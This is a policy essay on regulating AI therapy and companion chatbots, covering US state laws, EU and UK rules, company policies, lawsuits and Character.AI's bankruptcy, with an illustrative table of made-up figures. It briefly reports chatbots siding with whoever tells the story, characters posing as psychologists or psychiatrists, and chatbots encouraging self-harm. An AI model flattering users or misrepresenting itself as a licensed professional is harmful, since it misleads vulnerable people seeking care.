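The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that banning AI therapy may be worse than allowing it. In *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, it warns that the state could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment. Some chatbots have reduced depressive symptoms in trials, mostly when compared with a waiting list. But each product still has to be shown to be safe and effective, and a good result for one carefully designed chatbot is weak evidence about the others. The objection is a better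 argument for letting products earn approval than for leaving them all unrestricted.

Another objection is that adults may choose their own advisers. They may follow a horoscope, and nobody needs a licence to tell a friend to leave her husband. But Martin Bekker, an ethicist also quoted by Wits University, argues that manipulation violates autonomy, and that people who ask a chatbot for guidance are already partly fooling themselves into treating it as a person. His colleague Michele van Eck, a law professor, doubts that ordinary users can understand terms and conditions when half of lawyers can't. These are good reasons to forbid deception, but weaker reasons to refuse an adult who knows what she is talking to. The argument from choice is much weaker for children.

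Legislators also have trouble separating the advice they want to restrict from ordinary conversation. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, notes that a company could become subject to rules for "companion" chatbots merely by using a chatbot to build brand loyalty. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics of one bill on children's chatbots said it would have made companies and regulators decide what is factual. A legislature can avoid some of these problems by regulating what a company claims or builds rather than each sentence the model writes, but a company can then escape the rule by describing its product differently.

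Finally, human advice often can't be checked either, for example if the woman's sister tells her to leave. But her sister is advising one person and may have to live with the result. If a chatbot tends to side with whoever is telling the story, it does so in millions of quarrels. That scale also makes the fault easier to find and correct than it would be in human advisers, because a developer can retrain the model.

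### A user with a doctor and a user with nobody

Most of these arguments depend on what people would do without the chatbot. Suppose two women have the same worrying symptom, and both need urgent care. One has a doctor who could see her today, while the other can't afford a doctor and has nobody to ask. Their legislature is considering barring chatbots from advising people how soon to seek care.

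Of 1,000 hypothetical people who need urgent care, 700 are like the first woman and 300 are like the second. The numbers below are made up.

| | Get urgent care with the chatbot's advice | Get urgent care under the restriction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 people who would see a doctor instead | 560 (80%) | 665 (95%) | +105 |
| 300 people who would decide alone | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) | −60 |
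| Everyone | 800 | 845 | +45 |

The restriction helps on balance, but all of the benefit goes to people who already had a doctor, and those who had nobody to consult are worse off. At these rates, the restriction helps overall only if more than 57% of people would see a doctor instead (20 / (15 + 20)).

People who have a doctor don't always go to one. If only half of the 700 made an appointment and the others decided alone, about 78 fewer people would get urgent care under the restriction, instead of 45 more. The restriction would do the opposite of what the legislature wanted, even though nobody's access to doctors had changed.

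A referral would do better than a restriction in this example. The chatbot could give its advice and also tell the user which clinics are open. If a fifth of the 700 then saw a doctor, 21 more people would get urgent care. That benefit is smaller than 45, but the 300 would lose nothing.

The comparison depends on the 60%. If people deciding alone did just as well as people with a chatbot, the second woman would lose nothing under the restriction. Bean and colleagues found something close to this in their trial of medical scenarios. For depressive symptoms, however, people with a chatbot tended to do better than people with nothing. So a legislature could reasonably be stricter about using chatbots for medical decisions than for depressive symptoms.

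There is some evidence on how many people resemble each woman. In the West Health-Gallup survey, most people who used AI for health information also saw a doctor, though some couldn't afford a visit. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for personal guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. The other 78% may also have had one, because many people wouldn't think to mention it. Anthropic also says it can't tell from transcripts whom users would have asked instead.

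A legislature could therefore start with rules that would leave the second woman no worse off, such as a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed, a duty to refer people in crisis to help, and limits on selling what she types. It could require a clinical trial from any company that claims to treat an illness. Before it banned a kind of conversation for adults, it would need evidence that they do worse with a chatbot than with whatever they would use instead. For children, it could reasonably require companies to show that their products are safe.

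### Laws on AI therapy

Three US states passed the first laws aimed at AI therapy in 2025, with quite different rules. The table draws on the Illinois Act, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) and Utah's amendments.

| State and starting date | What a company may not do | What it may still do | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 7 May 2025 | Sell users' health information or what they type, or use what they type to target advertisements | Offer a mental health chatbot that discloses it is AI | $2,500 |
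| Nevada, 1 July 2025 | Claim that AI can provide professional mental health care, or offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide it | Offer self-help products that don't claim to provide professional care | $15,000 |
| Illinois, 1 August 2025 | Offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Offer self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy | $10,000 |

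None of the three forbids a resident to ask a chatbot about her feelings. The duties fall on companies and professionals.

The scope of the Illinois Act is unclear. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. That could include an ordinary chatbot comforting a widower, but the exception for self-help material might exempt that conversation. The Act also doesn't specify whether a company commits one violation per product, per user or per conversation. One $10,000 fine would matter little to a large developer, but 10,000 fines would total $100 million.

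Illinois is stricter with therapists. A licensed professional may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. These limits would probably rule out the use of AI in the Stockholm trial, where it gave patients feedback in place of a therapist. The Act has no procedure for approving such a use on the basis of good results.

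Nevada's wording has a different gap. That part of the law covers an app that clinicians have built to give therapy, but seems not to cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has "specifically programmed" to do so, even if people regularly use it for therapy. The state could therefore remove the more careful product and leave the less careful one. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI in place of counsellors, psychologists or social workers for pupils' mental health. It requires a state agency to publish guidance on AI use for people seeking care, along with information on free or low-cost crisis services.

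The ban on claims is easier to defend. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A notice in smaller type tells users to treat everything it says as fiction. Nevada's law bars a company from having its system suggest, even implicitly, that the system is a mental health care provider. Users can still talk to the same model under another name, so they lose only the false impression that it is a psychologist.

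Utah allows mental health chatbots and tries to make them safer. They must disclose that they are AI before a user starts, again if she has been away for more than seven days, and whenever she asks. A company can gain a defence against certain claims under the state's professional licensing law if it files a safety policy and follows it. The policy must involve licensed therapists, set out how the company responds to acute danger, and put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The company must also test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is sensible but hard to meet honestly, because the company would need to know how often ordinary therapy makes people worse.

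Utah first tried the idea on a small scale. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the state's AI office used a programme of supervised experiments to make an agreement with the supplier of a mental health chatbot for students, and this helped shape the law.

More states followed in 2026. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, reports that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word in June and that Vermont passed its own version the same month. Since July, Tennessee has barred companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, also lists Colorado and Maine. Her count of seven includes Tennessee, whose law restricts what companies may claim rather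 than what a chatbot may do.

California's legislature also passed SB 903, a bill on AI in therapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. The bill would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he found the restrictions too broad, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions. He signed a narrower bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing tasks that the law reserves for licensed clinicians and extends medical confidentiality to health care chatbots. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a health care licence.

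### Companion chatbots and children

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Moen counted twelve such laws in eleven states by late October 2026. New York's has been in force since 5 November 2025. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the New York law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer those users to crisis services and regularly remind all users that they are talking to AI.

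California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in Oregon and Washington follow on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that all three require disclosure and a procedure for responding to self-harm, and let individuals sue. Washington adds rules on design features that encourage people to keep using a chatbot.

States differ in who must get the reminders and how often. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users. California requires them only for minors, also every three hours. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

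Most of these laws exempt virtual assistants, customer service tools and other products whose main purpose isn't companionship. A lonely man's legal protection may therefore depend on how the company describes its chatbot, even if the conversation is the same.

California has moved gradually towards stricter rules for children. In 2025 its legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*. That standard is very demanding because a persistent user can get a language model to produce almost any text. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it could amount to a total ban. He argued that the state can't prepare young people for a future full of AI by "preventing their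 use of these tools altogether" (PYMNTS, 2025).

On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119 instead. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says the new law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows a child who suffers actual harm to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf. An audit can find a fault before a child encounters it, but only if the auditors test the long, emotional conversations in which safeguards are most likely to fail.

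### Europe, Britain and medical devices

From August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This is a labelling rule, so a chatbot that complies may still advise someone to leave her partner or stop taking her medicine.

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that people share or find through search. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots if they let users share content with each other or search several websites. Under that description, the Act largely did not cover bad advice given in a private conversation by any other chatbot.

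The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A company can often avoid review by selling its chatbot for general well-being, even if users ask it about depression. The agency had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

### What companies restrict themselves

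OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. As written, this rule is close to the Illinois model. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health three months later, so the rule evidently doesn't stop ChatGPT from discussing a user's own symptoms.

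OpenAI relies more on judgment for the model's behaviour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published in October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, human agency and care. The model is to serve what people value within firm boundaries that the company sets. Relying on judgment could suit questions such as the one about the partner, where a fixed rule would often be too blunt. But outsiders would find it much harder to test whether a chatbot respects a user's agency enough than whether it gives a crisis number when someone mentions suicide, which they can test easily.

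Anthropic says Claude isn't designed to provide medical guidance or professional care, and that in high-stakes conversations Claude acknowledges its limits and recommends human guidance. These conversations include questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. The company doesn't refuse such questions outright. It plans to develop safety tests for each subject, with particular attention to people who have no one else to ask.

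A company can change its restrictions within days, much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it can drop them just as quickly, and a user refused by one chatbot can ask another. Voluntary restrictions therefore work best where a competitor would gain little by ignoring them.

### Enforcement and the end of Character.AI

Officials have been able to act under existing laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are applying rules on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising to AI. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists, treating this as the unlicensed practice of medicine. *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026) urges every other state to do the same. *AI Companions Face FTC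 Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under data protection law, in a decision that cited its age checks.

These cases show that officials can act, but not whether users are better off. The Illinois and Nevada laws have been in force for more than a year, and nobody seems to have published data on whether residents now see therapists more often, use general chatbots instead or go without help. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025. If calls to crisis lines rose by 6% in Illinois and by 4% in a neighbouring state, the law might account for the extra two points, provided no other change affected only one of the states. Researchers could run a second test using Rhode Island's near copy of the law.

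Families have also sued AI companion platforms for wrongful death, and Mills reports that the platforms settled five cases. These settlements leave open whether the chatbots caused the deaths, because no court had to decide.

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits it had faced over the deaths of underage users may have contributed to its failure, but start-ups also fail because they spend more than they earn, and the bankruptcy alone doesn't show which mattered more.

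Other companies now have a reason to take more care, but liability has serious weaknesses as a substitute for restriction. It comes after the harm, and a family has to show that the chatbot contributed to a death that might have had several causes. The company may also be unable to pay. If ten families had won $20 million each, the auction price would have covered at most 16% of the total, even with no other creditors. A legislature that wants to rely on lawsuits could require companies with companion chatbots to carry insurance, as many places require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to examine a chatbot before anyone was hurt.

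Character.AI says that its service will keep running under a buyer after its bankruptcy, and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. People who had chosen to confide in Character.AI's characters had no say in who would buy the company.
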